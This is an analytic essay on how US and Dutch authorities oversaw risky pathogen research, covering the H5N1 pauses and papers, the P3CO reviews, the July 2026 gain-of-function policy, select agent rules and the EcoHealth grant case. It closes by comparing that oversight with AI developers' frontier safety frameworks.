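Scientists stopped voluntarily when they had little to lose. In 1974 they gave up a few months of work with recombinant DNA, then a new technique, and in 2024 they gave up the distant goal of making mirror bacteria. The H5N1 researchers had more to lose, but their most important results were already on the way to publication. No group in these cases voluntarily abandoned an established line of research that was producing papers and grants.

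Control of funding mattered most once researchers wanted to resume work. Kawaoka had signed the letter ending the H5N1 pause but still had to wait for US officials before restarting. From 2014 to 2017, NIH could hold back 11 projects whether or not the researchers agreed.

A narrow scope helped to direct a pause at the right experiments. The scope of the 1974 and 2012 pauses was fairly clear because the people who wrote them did that kind of work and described specific experiments. The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus, but NIH later exempted almost half of the projects it had stopped. The 2025 order covered every pathogen and left officials to work out which experiments were dangerous, and the results satisfied neither side. A narrow pause lets researchers continue with anything just outside it, but it makes clear what they have agreed to stop.

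Pauses lasted longer when outsiders set the conditions for ending them. The two US government pauses lasted until officials had written new rules, which they did slowly. Such delays are useful if the suspended work is dangerous, but harmful if the pause covers something like a tuberculosis study by mistake. In the H5N1 case, the outside condition achieved little because the people who wanted to resume could decide for themselves that it had been met.

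None of the pauses that had an end condition required anyone to show that the risk had fallen below an agreed level. To end their pauses, the Asilomar scientists needed a set of guidelines, and the influenza researchers needed governments to clarify their rules. The US government twice made adopting a policy the condition for ending its own pause. The 2014 pause did produce the Gryphon risk assessment, but to lift it NIH needed only a procedure for deciding, not a finding that any particular experiment was safe enough.

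## What review boards stopped in virology

The health department's P3CO group, whose reviews replaced the 2014 funding pause, examined only four projects in about seven years. Either researchers rarely proposed work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, or most such proposals never reached the group.

A review is a sequence of steps. Someone flags a project as possibly dangerous, a board examines it, a funder decides what to do, and someone checks that the researchers comply. If everyone complies with the decision, the share of dangerous work that the review stops is

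**share flagged × share of flagged work refused**

However strict a review board is, it can stop only the dangerous projects that officials send it. Suppose researchers propose 100 dangerous projects and officials flag 10 of them for review. A board that refuses half of those stops five, and a board that refuses all of them stops ten. If officials flagged 50 projects instead, even a board that refused only half of them would stop 25.

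### Reviewing the H5N1 papers after the experiments

The NSABB first received the H5N1 ferret studies in the autumn of 2011, when the experiments were over and the government asked it about the two unpublished papers. The board has up to 25 voting members, from fields including microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing, and considers issues at the government's request, according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*. Because the modified viruses already existed, the board's advice could affect who learned how to make them but couldn't undo any risk the laboratories had already taken.

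In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that *Nature* and *Science* publish the main findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had no authority over either journal, so this was only a request. The plan also required a system for giving the missing details to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them, and none existed. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting recommended a longer research pause and preferred to publish the papers in full after a delay.

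The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. This time it voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 votes to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. The revisions made the risks clearer, for example by explaining that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. The members had also heard new evidence that the findings could help surveillance, and most no longer thought the papers would immediately help someone who wanted to cause harm.

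Michael Osterholm, a dissenting member, complained afterwards that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that result. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, accepted the board's new advice in April, and the papers came out in May and June. The Dutch government, which had more power than the board, made Fouchier get an export licence before he could send the final version to *Science*, but it granted the licence.

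The board may have been right both times, because it had more information in March than in December. But the review only delayed publication and improved the papers, and the journals withheld none of the methods that had worried the board.

On the first day of the March meeting, the government announced a policy requiring its agencies to look for risks earlier. Agencies had to review all the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including proposals (Akst, *Risky Research Review*).

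### Four projects in seven years

The health department's preparedness agency, ASPR, coordinated the P3CO reviews. ASPR's *Research Reviews* gives the outcome of all four.

| Project | Sent for review | The group's conclusion | What NIH did |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bird flu viruses spread between mammals | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019; support ended in August 2020 |
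| How H7N9 bird flu could spread through the air | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019; support has since ended |
| A network of influenza research centres | 2019 | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the other work, until March 2021 |
| Not disclosed | 2024 | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | Funded none of the project |

The two approved projects had passed NIH's scientific review in 2013 and were already receiving money when the 2014 pause began. The researchers then had to spend the money on other work. These two were probably among the 11 projects still on hold when the pause ended. If so, the pause permanently stopped at most nine projects.

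The P3CO group decided that no safer method could answer either project's question equally well. It suggested changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and NIH made them conditions of the funding. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) confirms that the conditions matched the group's advice and included extra reporting.

The refusals are harder to assess, because the department doesn't release details of proposals it declines to fund. Official accounts of the 2019 referral also differ. ASPR reports that the group found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. But GAO wrote in 2023 that the group had found the proposal acceptable with more safeguards, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that didn't involve an enhanced pathogen. In both accounts, NIH didn't fund the enhanced-pathogen work. But if GAO is right, the group refused only one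 project in four, and it was the researchers or NIH who kept the enhanced-pathogen work out of the 2019 project.

Even if the group did refuse two of the four, a sample of four is too small to estimate how strict it was. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the refusal rate would be about 7 to 93 percent.

The group could also only advise, so it couldn't have stopped NIH from funding a project. Health department officials told GAO that the National Security Council had decided, while the White House was writing the 2017 guidance, that only the funding agency could approve a grant or attach conditions to it. NIH is not known to have funded any work that the group had advised against.

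### What the group never saw

The P3CO group could review only what a funding agency referred to it. All four projects it received came from the infectious disease institute, one of NIH's 27 institutes and centres. This is to be expected, since that institute funds most of the relevant research, but it meant that the system relied heavily on one institute to recognise dangerous proposals among its own.

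The rules required agencies to refer research that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. GAO found that nobody had defined the phrase. One expert told GAO that one reader might think such a pathogen had to be more likely than not, while another might think it had to be certain. Health department officials agreed that more clarity would help, but NIH officials said the criteria were already clear. The infectious disease institute had nevertheless written its own guidance, under which staff were to refer a proposal if in doubt.

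The definition could also exclude research because nobody yet knew how dangerous a virus was. NIH officials told GAO that EcoHealth Alliance's work on newly discovered bat coronaviruses fell outside the rules because nobody had shown that those viruses could infect people. One purpose of the research was to find out whether such viruses threatened people. A rule that covers only viruses already known to be dangerous will miss some of the experiments that first show a virus is dangerous.

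There is no good way to estimate how much dangerous work the group missed. GAO reported in 2026 that from December 2017 to June 2024, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving any of the 15 agents covered by the 2012 policy. Comparing that number with the four referrals doesn't give a meaningful referral rate, because it includes all work with a listed agent, even vaccine tests and studies of toxins that can't spread from person to person. It also counts projects that last several years more than once, and leaves out both proposals that NIH rejected and work on unlisted pathogens, such as the virus that causes COVID-19. Calculating a true rate would require the number of proposals that might have created an enhanced pathogen, which nobody has published.

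Defenders of the system can also point to work that researchers gave up before the group saw it. When the infectious disease institute decided that a proposal needed a P3CO review, it let researchers change the experiment, remove the dangerous part or submit a new proposal instead. Some may never have proposed such work, because they expected a long review.

Let *d* be the share of dangerous projects that researchers drop or make safe before referral. The share stopped then becomes

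**d + (1 − d) × share flagged × share refused**

If researchers drop 20 of the 100 projects in the earlier example, 80 remain. If officials flag 10 percent of those, or eight, and the board refuses half of the eight, it stops four. Review has then stopped 24 projects, but only four of the 24 appear in the board's record. This defence is plausible, but NIH hasn't published how often researchers chose each option, so *d* could be 20 percent or close to zero. We also don't know how many of the dropped experiments somebody else later funded.

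### What officials kept secret

The department also kept much of the process confidential, including who sat on the P3CO group. Officials told GAO that staff had received threats because people thought they were involved in gain-of-function research, which is a good reason not to publish names. But the department didn't publish the members' qualifications either, and GAO said in 2023 that it therefore couldn't judge whether the group had the right expertise. The department also didn't explain how the group weighed each criterion.

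Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby objected in the *Washington Post* in February 2019 that the department had approved the two bird flu projects without telling the public, who learned of the decision from a news report in *Science*.

GAO recommended in 2023 that the department define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about the group and its methods. By December 2025 it had done neither. GAO found in 2026 that agencies were already collecting more information about risky research and sending it to the White House but not publishing it. Some officials were willing to publish more, including how many proposals their agencies had turned down because of the risk. That number would help outsiders calculate the refusal rate, though they would still need to know what the agencies had failed to flag.

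For its 2026 report, GAO examined the agencies' written procedures but not whether staff followed them. Checking compliance is the last step in a review and the easiest to neglect, since a board can attach good conditions to a grant and never learn whether the laboratory met them. GAO found that NIH cited biosafety standards in the terms of the EcoHealth grant but didn't monitor whether grantees complied with them. Government inspectors do visit laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens, but those visits couldn't make up for a failure to refer a project for review.

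The government tried to make the rules clearer in May 2024. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave the new policy an A minus for being more specific, but was disappointed that the public still wouldn't get detailed information about risky projects. In written testimony for a Senate hearing that July, Carrie Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, defended the American approach, arguing that oversight had to be flexible and had clearly been changing as new threats emerged. President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, so it was never tested.

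### What the July 2026 policy bans

The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the main change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to rules based on the possible consequences of the research. Like the 2025 order, the policy can apply to any pathogen or toxin.

The policy bans federal funding for an experiment if it meets two conditions. The experiment must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

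1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the protection that a vaccine gives;
3. helping the agent resist prevention or treatment, or avoid detection;
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues the agent can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent;
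7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

It must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a serious loss of agricultural trade.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, which meets both conditions | Banned |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which might meet them | Allowed only after a new national board reviews it |
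| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Banned |
| Other research abroad that could threaten health or security | Allowed only after the funder assesses the threat and the institution's oversight |

The U.S. government exempts research done entirely on computers from its rules, unless the research involves certain foreign entities. The rules do apply once someone proposes to make what the computer designed.

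The P3CO group could approve a dangerous experiment if it thought the benefits justified the risks. The new board only makes sure that a borderline project stays outside the banned category. The researchers' safety plan has to include changes that keep the experiments from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. The P3CO group approved two projects on how bird flu spreads, and the new policy would probably ban them.

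It is still unclear which experiments are banned and which the board can review, because the policy doesn't define "substantial risk", the term that separates them. It does explain that research has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". A footnote adds that a project's contribution to vaccines or treatments should be weighed against the possible harm, but doesn't explain how. According to Huxiu, scientists complain that researchers will find it hard to tell in advance whether they are breaking the rules.

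### How a proposal moves through the new system

The policy gives almost everyone involved in a grant some responsibility for catching dangerous work:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the proposal is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and confirms the decision in writing. This statement is called an attestation.
2. If the research might qualify, the researcher and a committee at their institution write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five qualified members with no conflict of interest over the project. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.
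3. The funding agency checks the attestations for proposals it is considering and looks for research that the applicants failed to flag.
4. For a potentially dangerous project, the researcher and the committee then write a full assessment and a safety plan. The agency sends these to the national board.
5. The board makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable, and the agency decides whether to fund the work.
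6. If the agency does, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researchers are following the plan.

Agencies can ask for a faster review if the research is needed for a declared emergency or is critical to national security, and the board should finish that review within 30 days. If an experiment turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

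The single national board will serve every federal funding agency. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish an annual report on its recommendations, so it should be much more open than the P3CO group. The policy calls it an "independent third-party review body", but the funding agencies set it up, its members will include government officials, and the funder still makes the final decision.

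The more important change is at the flagging stage, where the board may randomly audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year. In these, researchers have said that their work isn't covered. Suppose that researchers again flag ten of 100 dangerous projects and wrongly clear the other 90. Auditing a quarter of those 90 would cover about 22 projects. If the auditors recognised all of them as dangerous, about 32 projects would be flagged instead of ten, and a board that refused half would stop 16 instead of five.

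That is the most a 25 percent audit could achieve in this example. The policy allows the board to audit but doesn't require it to, and an auditor might misjudge a proposal that had already fooled a funding agency. Because applicants throughout the life sciences must file attestations, a random sample would be mostly harmless work. The board would find more mistakes for the same effort if it focused on researchers who modify pathogens.

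The penalties also encourage researchers to flag their work. The government can withdraw current funding and bar a researcher or institution from federal life sciences money for up to five years, including for a deliberately false attestation or for failing to recognise and report dangerous work. Researchers face no comparable penalty for flagging harmless work, so many will probably flag anything doubtful. That would catch more dangerous projects but could overwhelm the board. NIH supports 200 to 300 projects a year on the 15 listed agents. If the board received only a tenth as many cases, it would have 20 to 30 a year, while the P3CO group had four in about seven years. The board might then miss its 90-day target or approve cases without proper review.

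### Research with private money

A university that takes federal life sciences funding has to check all its research in the field, whoever pays for it. Every year it has to tell its main federal funder about any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research it does with other money. The policy "strongly encourage[s]" the university to prevent the dangerous kind but doesn't forbid it. The information could still be useful, because GAO found in 2023 that White House officials couldn't say how much research on enhanced pathogens was privately funded.

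Companies and institutes with no federal funding don't have to report anything. The government encourages them to follow similar rules and warns that they could find it harder to get federal money later if they don't. This warning gives a company that never intends to apply little reason to comply. A group of officials will consider further regulation or legislation, but for now a privately funded laboratory can avoid this review.

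### Whether the new board is operating

The funding agencies were supposed to set up the board by 18 October 2026 and issue detailed guidance to research institutions by 17 November. The institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create their committees.

The board doesn't appear to have started work. ASPR lists no reviews under the new policy. It says a federally funded research centre will run the board and more details will follow "at a later date". Such a centre is an outside organisation that works for the government under a long-term contract.

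The 2025 suspension remains in force during the delay, so dangerous research cannot continue. Without a board, all other work awaiting its review is stopped too, including work it might have approved quickly.

Supporters think the new system will be simpler and stricter. The U.S. government says the system replaces several "complex and subjective policies" with one clear standard. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes an article by NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, who argued that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue". If he is right, a ban has an advantage over case-by-case review, because nobody has to persuade a board that a particular experiment is too dangerous.

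Critics disagree about whether the policy will stop too much or too little. Lipsitch, now at Stanford University, has wanted stricter controls for years. But he told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could apply this policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general. Both could be right, since a cautious university may abandon harmless work while a confident researcher elsewhere attests that a dangerous experiment isn't covered.

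The American Society for Microbiology (2026) said that it supports robust oversight, but that trained professionals already work under strict rules. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. A critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. The gap was visible under P3CO, where the old group had no way to look for projects that funders hadn't sent it. On membership, the policy lists the kinds of expertise the board needs but leaves the appointments to the funding agencies.

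### A proposed board that could refuse funding

Congress has considered a stronger board. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board to examine proposals for federal funding of high-risk research. A 2024 version of the bill would have made the board an independent agency within the executive branch. According to GAO's summary of the 2025 bills, the board would "review and approve" the funding, so an agency would need its consent to pay for a dangerous experiment.

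| | P3CO group | Board in the July 2026 policy | Board in the proposed Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Inside the health department | Set up by the funding agencies, run by a federally funded research centre | A separate federal agency |
| Power over funding | Recommends | Recommends | Approves or refuses |
| Privately funded research | Not covered | Not reviewed, though some institutions must report it | Not covered |
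| Status | Replaced | Apparently not yet operating | Not law |

An independent board would have less reason than a funding agency to protect a favoured research programme. A law would also be harder to change than a policy. Since 2017 the White House has issued three sets of rules for this research and withdrawn one before it took effect. But if a board with a veto became too cautious, researchers would have no other federal agency to turn to, even for work that might prevent a pandemic.

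Under the House version of the bill, the board could add new categories of research to its remit by majority vote. It could then respond to a new technique without waiting for Congress, and would depend less on a definition written years earlier. But even with a veto, the board could not block proposals it never saw.

Senator Rand Paul reported the bill from committee to the full Senate without changes on 17 September 2025. It doesn't appear to have passed either chamber since, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't approve it before its current term ends in January 2027.

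## Containment rules, grant conditions and penalties

Review boards do their work before an experiment starts. After that, safety depends on what people do in the laboratory, often for years, and on whether anyone else would find out if they broke the rules. Four tests help to compare the rules that apply at this stage:

1. Does the rule apply whoever pays for the work?
2. Can an outsider inspect the laboratory or its records?
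3. Does the laboratory have to report its own failures?
4. Does breaking the rule cost anything?

In the United States, the safety rules that apply to a laboratory depend largely on who funds it. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, apart from a programme for certain listed pathogens and toxins. Laboratories that work with anything else mostly follow guidance, the terms of their grants and their own policies.

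### Biosafety levels

Laboratories use four biosafety levels, each adding precautions to the one below. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy people ill. Level 2 is for moderate hazards such as salmonella. Level 3 is for pathogens that can cause serious disease through the air, such as tuberculosis, and the building has to draw air inwards so that none leaks out. Level 4 is for viruses like Ebola, and staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets.

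The American version of these levels comes from a manual that CDC and NIH publish. GAO describes the manual as advisory, though some agencies make following it a condition of their grants. The institution doing the work chooses the level, according to the Congressional Research Service. This makes some sense because the institution knows its own building and staff, but it also has to pay for any extra containment, which gives it a reason to decide it doesn't need any.

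In its August 2026 draft biosafety policy, NIH proposes to strengthen the safety committees that oversee this work at each institution. A company that takes no federal money would still risk little by ignoring the manual, unless it handled a listed pathogen.

### The Federal Select Agent Program

The Federal Select Agent Program is much stricter. Anyone in the United States who wants to keep or use a "select agent", such as anthrax, Ebola or the toxin ricin, has to register, whether they work for a company, a university or the government. The CDC and the agriculture department run it together.

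An applicant lists the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. The FBI checks those people's records, and inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate. The laboratory usually has to renew the certificate every three years, and inspectors can also arrive unannounced. Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release immediately. Someone who knowingly possesses a select agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years, and the government can fine people and institutions that break the rules.

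| Select Agent Program in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| People approved for access | 8,902 |
| People barred after a records check | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Restricted experiments approved | 2 |
| Restricted experiments refused | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |
| People given medical checks or treatment after a release | 945 |
| Resulting illnesses | 0 |
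| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

A restricted experiment needs specific approval in advance. There were only two requests in 2024, both involving botulinum toxin. The number is low partly because the definition is narrow. It covers certain work on drug resistance, on the most lethal toxins, and on hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. It does not cover making bird flu spread more easily, the experiment people have argued about since 2011. A laboratory would still have to add such work to its registration, and the programme would have to approve the change.

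A "release" can be anything from a needle-stick injury to a spill outside a safety cabinet, so the total of 273 may be less alarming than it sounds. Unregistered laboratories filed 190 of the reports. These are typically hospital or diagnostic laboratories, where staff may handle a patient's sample before anyone knows what is in it. They also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical attention. Registered laboratories reported the other 83 releases, after which 69 people needed checks or treatment.

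Of the 273 releases, 231 exposed somebody at work, and none of those exposures led to illness. This is encouraging, but by the statistical rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby used against Fouchier, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 1.3 percent. Early treatment may have prevented some illnesses, which is a good argument for compulsory reporting, because a worker who reports an accident can get antibiotics the same day.

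But the programme can count only what people report. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, and the university didn't tell CDC. A small watchdog group called the Sunshine Project found out the following year through a public records request. CDC then suspended the university's work on select agents, and in 2008 the university paid a $1 million fine. The government imposed the penalty only because an outsider had requested the records, and a private company doesn't have to answer such requests.

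The programme also covers only the agents on its list. It reports that no laboratory worker has died since 2003 from a select agent in a regulated laboratory. That record excludes a University of Chicago geneticist who died of plague in 2009 after working with a weakened strain, because the regulations exempted that strain.

### Anthrax, bird flu and smallpox in 2014

In June 2014, a CDC bioterrorism response laboratory in Atlanta sent anthrax samples to two other CDC laboratories with lower containment. Staff believed they had killed the bacteria, but their procedure wasn't reliable for anthrax, and nobody senior had approved a written plan for the work. They had checked a portion of the samples for growth after 24 hours and seen none. The test plates happened to stay in an incubator for another week before someone noticed bacteria growing on one. CDC offered antibiotics to dozens of staff,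 none of whom became ill.

While investigating the anthrax accident, CDC's leaders learned about another one. That spring, the agency's influenza laboratory had sent the agriculture department a sample of what its staff thought was a fairly mild bird flu virus. The chickens that received it died, and in May the department's scientists found that the sample also contained H5N1. A CDC scientist had probably contaminated it while rushing through work on both viruses. CDC's influenza staff knew about the mistake for about six weeks before they told the agency's leaders. The rules, which CDC helps to enforce, required them to report a release immediately.

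On 1 July, staff clearing out an FDA laboratory on the NIH campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a cold storage room. Two still contained live virus. By international agreement, only two laboratories may keep smallpox, one at CDC and one in Russia.

Inspectors found none of these problems. The first came to light because some plates were thrown out late, the second because chickens died, and the third because of an office move. A level 3 laboratory with excellent doors and airflow can still post a live pathogen, because containment doesn't stop staff from sending out a sample they have mislabelled or wrongly believe to be dead.

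CDC temporarily closed the anthrax and influenza laboratories and stopped all shipments from its level 3 and 4 laboratories while it reviewed its procedures. The head of the anthrax laboratory resigned. CDC also appointed a senior official for laboratory safety and brought in outside advisers. The White House asked federal laboratories to search their stocks, and NIH found more forgotten material, including ricin and plague bacteria.

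The changes came too late to catch a larger mistake of the same kind. In May 2015 a company in Maryland discovered that supposedly dead anthrax from Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, was alive. Dugway had been sending out such samples for more than ten years, to laboratories in all 50 states. The government responded to these two serious failures in 2017 by changing the select agent regulations to require laboratories to prove that their methods of killing a pathogen work.

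### What NIH could control in Wuhan

A grant condition can cover pathogens that aren't on any list and research in countries where American law doesn't apply. NIH tried such conditions with EcoHealth Alliance and its partner, the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Whether the conditions worked is a separate question from how COVID-19 began.

According to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), EcoHealth offered in 2016 to stop and tell NIH if one of its hybrid viruses grew unexpectedly well. NIH was then deciding whether the funding pause covered these viruses, and it made the offer a condition of the grant. If a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the strain it came from, EcoHealth had to stop experimenting with it and send NIH the data.

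NIH mistakenly left its own condition out of the 2017 award notice. When NIH restored it in June 2018, the new wording still required EcoHealth to report such a virus immediately, but didn't explicitly require it to stop.

EcoHealth's report on the year ending in May 2019 was due that September. It arrived on 3 August 2021, almost two years late and 11 days after NIH wrote that it was overdue. NIH's reviewers thought one experiment in it might have exceeded the limit.

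EcoHealth replied that the experiment had already appeared in the previous year's report. It also argued that the difference in growth had disappeared by the end of the experiment. It blamed the delay on NIH's online system, which it said had locked it out when it tried to file on time. NIH found no evidence of this in the system's logs. Its experts also concluded that the two reports more likely than not described different experiments.

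The original laboratory notebooks, which could have settled the matter, were in Wuhan. NIH asked EcoHealth for them in November 2021, and EcoHealth answered that it had no copies and had passed the request to the Wuhan institute. NIH asked again in January 2022. The institute never supplied them, and in August 2022 NIH ended the institute's part of the grant.

NIH's oversight looks poor on either account. If NIH is right, it learned of a possible breach more than two years after the experiment. If EcoHealth is right, the experiment took place in the year when NIH had left the condition out of the award notice, and NIH had the results for about three years before questioning them.

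The health department's inspector general faulted both EcoHealth and NIH in an audit published in January 2023. EcoHealth hadn't obtained the records it needed from Wuhan, and NIH hadn't followed up promptly when the report didn't arrive. The auditors also found about $89,000 in costs that EcoHealth shouldn't have charged to its grants. But they criticised NIH for cancelling the grant in April 2020 without following proper procedures. NIH had reversed that decision within three months, after EcoHealth appealed, and suspended the work instead.

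In September 2023 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) barred the Wuhan institute from US government funding for ten years. It suspended EcoHealth in May 2024. According to HHS (2025), EcoHealth responded four times before the final decision, once proposing a settlement in which it would accept conditions instead of a ban. On 17 January 2025 HHS barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years (Bloomberg Law, *Group Involved in Wuhan Virus Studies Debarred by US Health Dept*, 2025). EcoHealth had dismissed Daszak earlier that month.

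EcoHealth denied the allegations and said its work helped protect the public from pandemics. Both parties in Congress criticised EcoHealth, though they were bitterly divided over the origin of COVID-19. Democratic staff on the House committee investigating the pandemic concluded, in the title of their report, that EcoHealth had not caused the pandemic but "Did Engage in Questionable Professional Conduct".

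Such a ban is a severe penalty for a nonprofit that depends on government grants. It was much less of a threat to the Wuhan institute, a Chinese state laboratory that had received only about $600,000 from the NIH grant over five years. NIH had a legal right to see the institute's records, but it could enforce that right only by withdrawing money the institute could do without. The July 2026 policy avoids this problem by ending federal funding for research in China.

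A funder's staff can also be too close to the people they oversee. David Morens, a senior adviser at the NIH institute that funded EcoHealth, was a friend of Daszak. In 2024, House investigators published emails in which Morens discussed using a private account to avoid public records requests. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 to conspiracy to defraud the United States, in a case about hiding records on coronavirus research (NPR, *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records*, 2026). The plea doesn't show that EcoHealth broke its grant conditions, but public records requests are one of the few ways outsiders can check on a funder.

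### The Dutch export licence

In 2012 the Dutch government made Ron Fouchier get an export licence for his H5N1 paper under a European Union regulation on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The regulation covers information as well as objects, and the government argued that sending the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, would export knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus. Fouchier could have faced up to six years in prison for exporting it without a licence.

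Fouchier first said he would submit the paper without a licence, then applied for one under protest. The government granted it within days. Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that he had never needed one.

The regulation exempts "basic scientific research" and information already in the public domain, and Erasmus relied on both exemptions. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. It found that the research had a practical aim, so it wasn't basic research in the legal sense, and that the paper added to what others had already published. Many virologists were alarmed, because the same reasoning could apply to a lot of ordinary work on dangerous pathogens.

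Erasmus appealed, and in 2015 a higher court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside. It held that Erasmus had no case to bring, since the government had given it the licence it asked for. That left unresolved whether a Dutch virologist needs a licence to publish a similar paper. To get a clear answer, a scientist might have to be refused a licence or risk prosecution by publishing without one.

If the Dutch government had refused Fouchier an export licence, he could not lawfully have published his paper, even though the US government had paid for the research. But the licence decision came after the experiments, and the Dutch government allowed publication. Kawaoka, whose paper raised the same concerns, needed no such licence because American export controls generally exempt research that scientists intend to publish. He would still have published much of the same knowledge from Wisconsin if the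 Dutch government had refused Fouchier.

### Which rules are strongest

| Rank | Rule | Applies whoever pays? | Can an outsider inspect? | Must failures be reported? | Does a breach cost something? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select Agent Program | Yes | Yes, without warning | Yes, immediately | Yes: suspension, fines or prison |
| 2 | NIH grant conditions | No | On paper, but not in Wuhan | Yes, by the grantee | Yes, but years later |
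| 3 | Dutch export licence | Yes | Officials can read the paper, not visit the laboratory | No | Yes: up to six years in prison |
| 4 | US biosafety manual on its own | Yes, but only as advice | No | No | No |

The order of the middle two is debatable. The export licence has more legal force, but grant conditions rank higher because they apply to the experiment while it can still be stopped.

The Select Agent Program is the strongest of these controls, but it is less useful against gain-of-function research of concern than that suggests. It applies only in the United States, and its list won't include a newly discovered virus. It is also weaker when the government breaks its own rules, because fining a federal organisation would only move public money from one agency to another. About 13 percent of registered organisations are federal.

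Most of the evidence about these rules concerns compliance. Inspectors visit, laboratories file reports, and few lose their registration. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88 percent of them within its target of 30 working days. GAO made 58 recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research over a decade, and agencies had carried out all but nine by December 2025. These figures show that people are following procedures, but not how many accidents the procedures prevented.

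The evidence that risk has fallen is weaker. Prompt reporting probably helps, because exposed workers can get treatment, and so probably does the 2017 rule on killing pathogens, which addresses a mistake laboratories had made repeatedly. But the annual total of releases can rise because laboratories have become more dangerous or because staff have become more honest about reporting them, and the programme doesn't publish the hours worked, which are needed to calculate a rate. NIH's infectious disease institute recorded hours for its own laboratories, so Lipsitch and Inglesby could give a rate per worker.

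GAO has repeatedly asked for a single federal body to assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including those doing privately funded work on potential pandemic pathogens. As of December 2025, the government had not created one.

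## What AI labs have bound themselves to do, compared with virology

A laboratory needs a government certificate to keep anthrax, and inspectors can visit it without warning. A company needs no such permission in the United States to train an AI model more capable than any before it. Most of the rules it follows are in its own frontier safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve developers that have published such a framework.

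### How a framework works

A frontier safety framework has four steps:

1. The company defines a capability threshold, which is something a model could do that would make it dangerous.
2. It tests its models against the threshold.
3. If a model has reached the threshold, or the company can't rule that out, the company has to put stronger safeguards in place.
4. Someone decides whether the safeguards are good enough to continue.

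One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards for such a model include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on which trusted users can bypass them, and protection against theft.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. This improves on the US handling of the H5N1 papers, when the NSABB gave its advice after the viruses existed. But a company can usually test for a capability only once it has at least a partly trained model.

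Thresholds are also hard to define. P3CO reviewers had trouble with the phrase "reasonably anticipated", and Anthropic has had similar trouble with its threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is probably the cause, and further acceleration seems likely. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

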